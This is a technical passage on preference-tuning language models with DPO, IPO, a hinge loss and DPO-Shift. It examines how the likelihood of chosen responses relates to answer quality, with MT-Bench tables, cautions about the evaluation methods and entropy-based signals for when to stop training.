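All of these methods can make the curves look better. Shi and colleagues tested whether better curves mean better answers, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters from Cohere's Command R family. They trained the models with DPO, IPO or a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses once it is large enough, and ran six settings of each for one epoch. During training, they measured the average log-likelihood per token of held-out chosen responses. They also had the models answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to estimate how likely each answer was to beat one from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

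Neither a higher chosen likelihood nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses reliably meant better answers. The best checkpoints tended to have intermediate values. For both model sizes, a curve with one bend fitted the relation between chosen likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the general shape is more credible than the 25% figure. With DPO and IPO, the runs with the widest gaps often got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback.

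Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since it had no significant correlation with chosen likelihood. The main weakness is that the judge was a reward model, which has its own biases, and Shi and colleagues didn't check the result with human raters.

Their explanation is that a slightly lower chosen likelihood lets the model vary its answers more, which helps with unfamiliar prompts until the answers vary so much that some are poor. On two sets of trivia questions, which test factual recall, models with higher chosen likelihoods instead gave more accurate answers. This matches the difference between question answering and general instructions that Won and colleagues found with DPO-PG. The best chosen likelihood may therefore depend on what the model is for.

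Shi and colleagues also added an SFT term to DPO, with four weights and three values of beta. Where the term hardly changed the chosen likelihood, it hardly changed answer quality. This suggests that the term affects quality mainly by changing that likelihood, and that it can change the likelihood too much.

The MT-Bench scores from the DPO-Shift experiments give a second test, because f controls the chosen likelihood fairly directly:

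| f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (highest chosen likelihood) | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Protecting the chosen response most strongly gave the worst scores on both models. On Llama, fixed f values of 0.8 and 0.9 did better than DPO, but on Qwen no fixed value did. The best Qwen score, 7.04, came from raising f from 0.95 to 1 during training. Yang and colleagues tried 16 variants on each model, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the best variant could easily beat DPO by luck.

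On Llama, the 0.95 setting had much lower perplexity on the chosen test responses, but its MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift usually beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was near 1. But they had told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps the model near such answers.

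If the chosen likelihood can be too high as well as too low, developers need another way to tell when to stop training. Shi and colleagues suggest watching the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first and later fell, and it often started falling when the answers started getting worse. Under the hinge loss, it kept rising even as quality declined. The sign of decline in that case was a drop in the ten tokens' total probability as the model's output became more random, so a developer would need to watch both measures.
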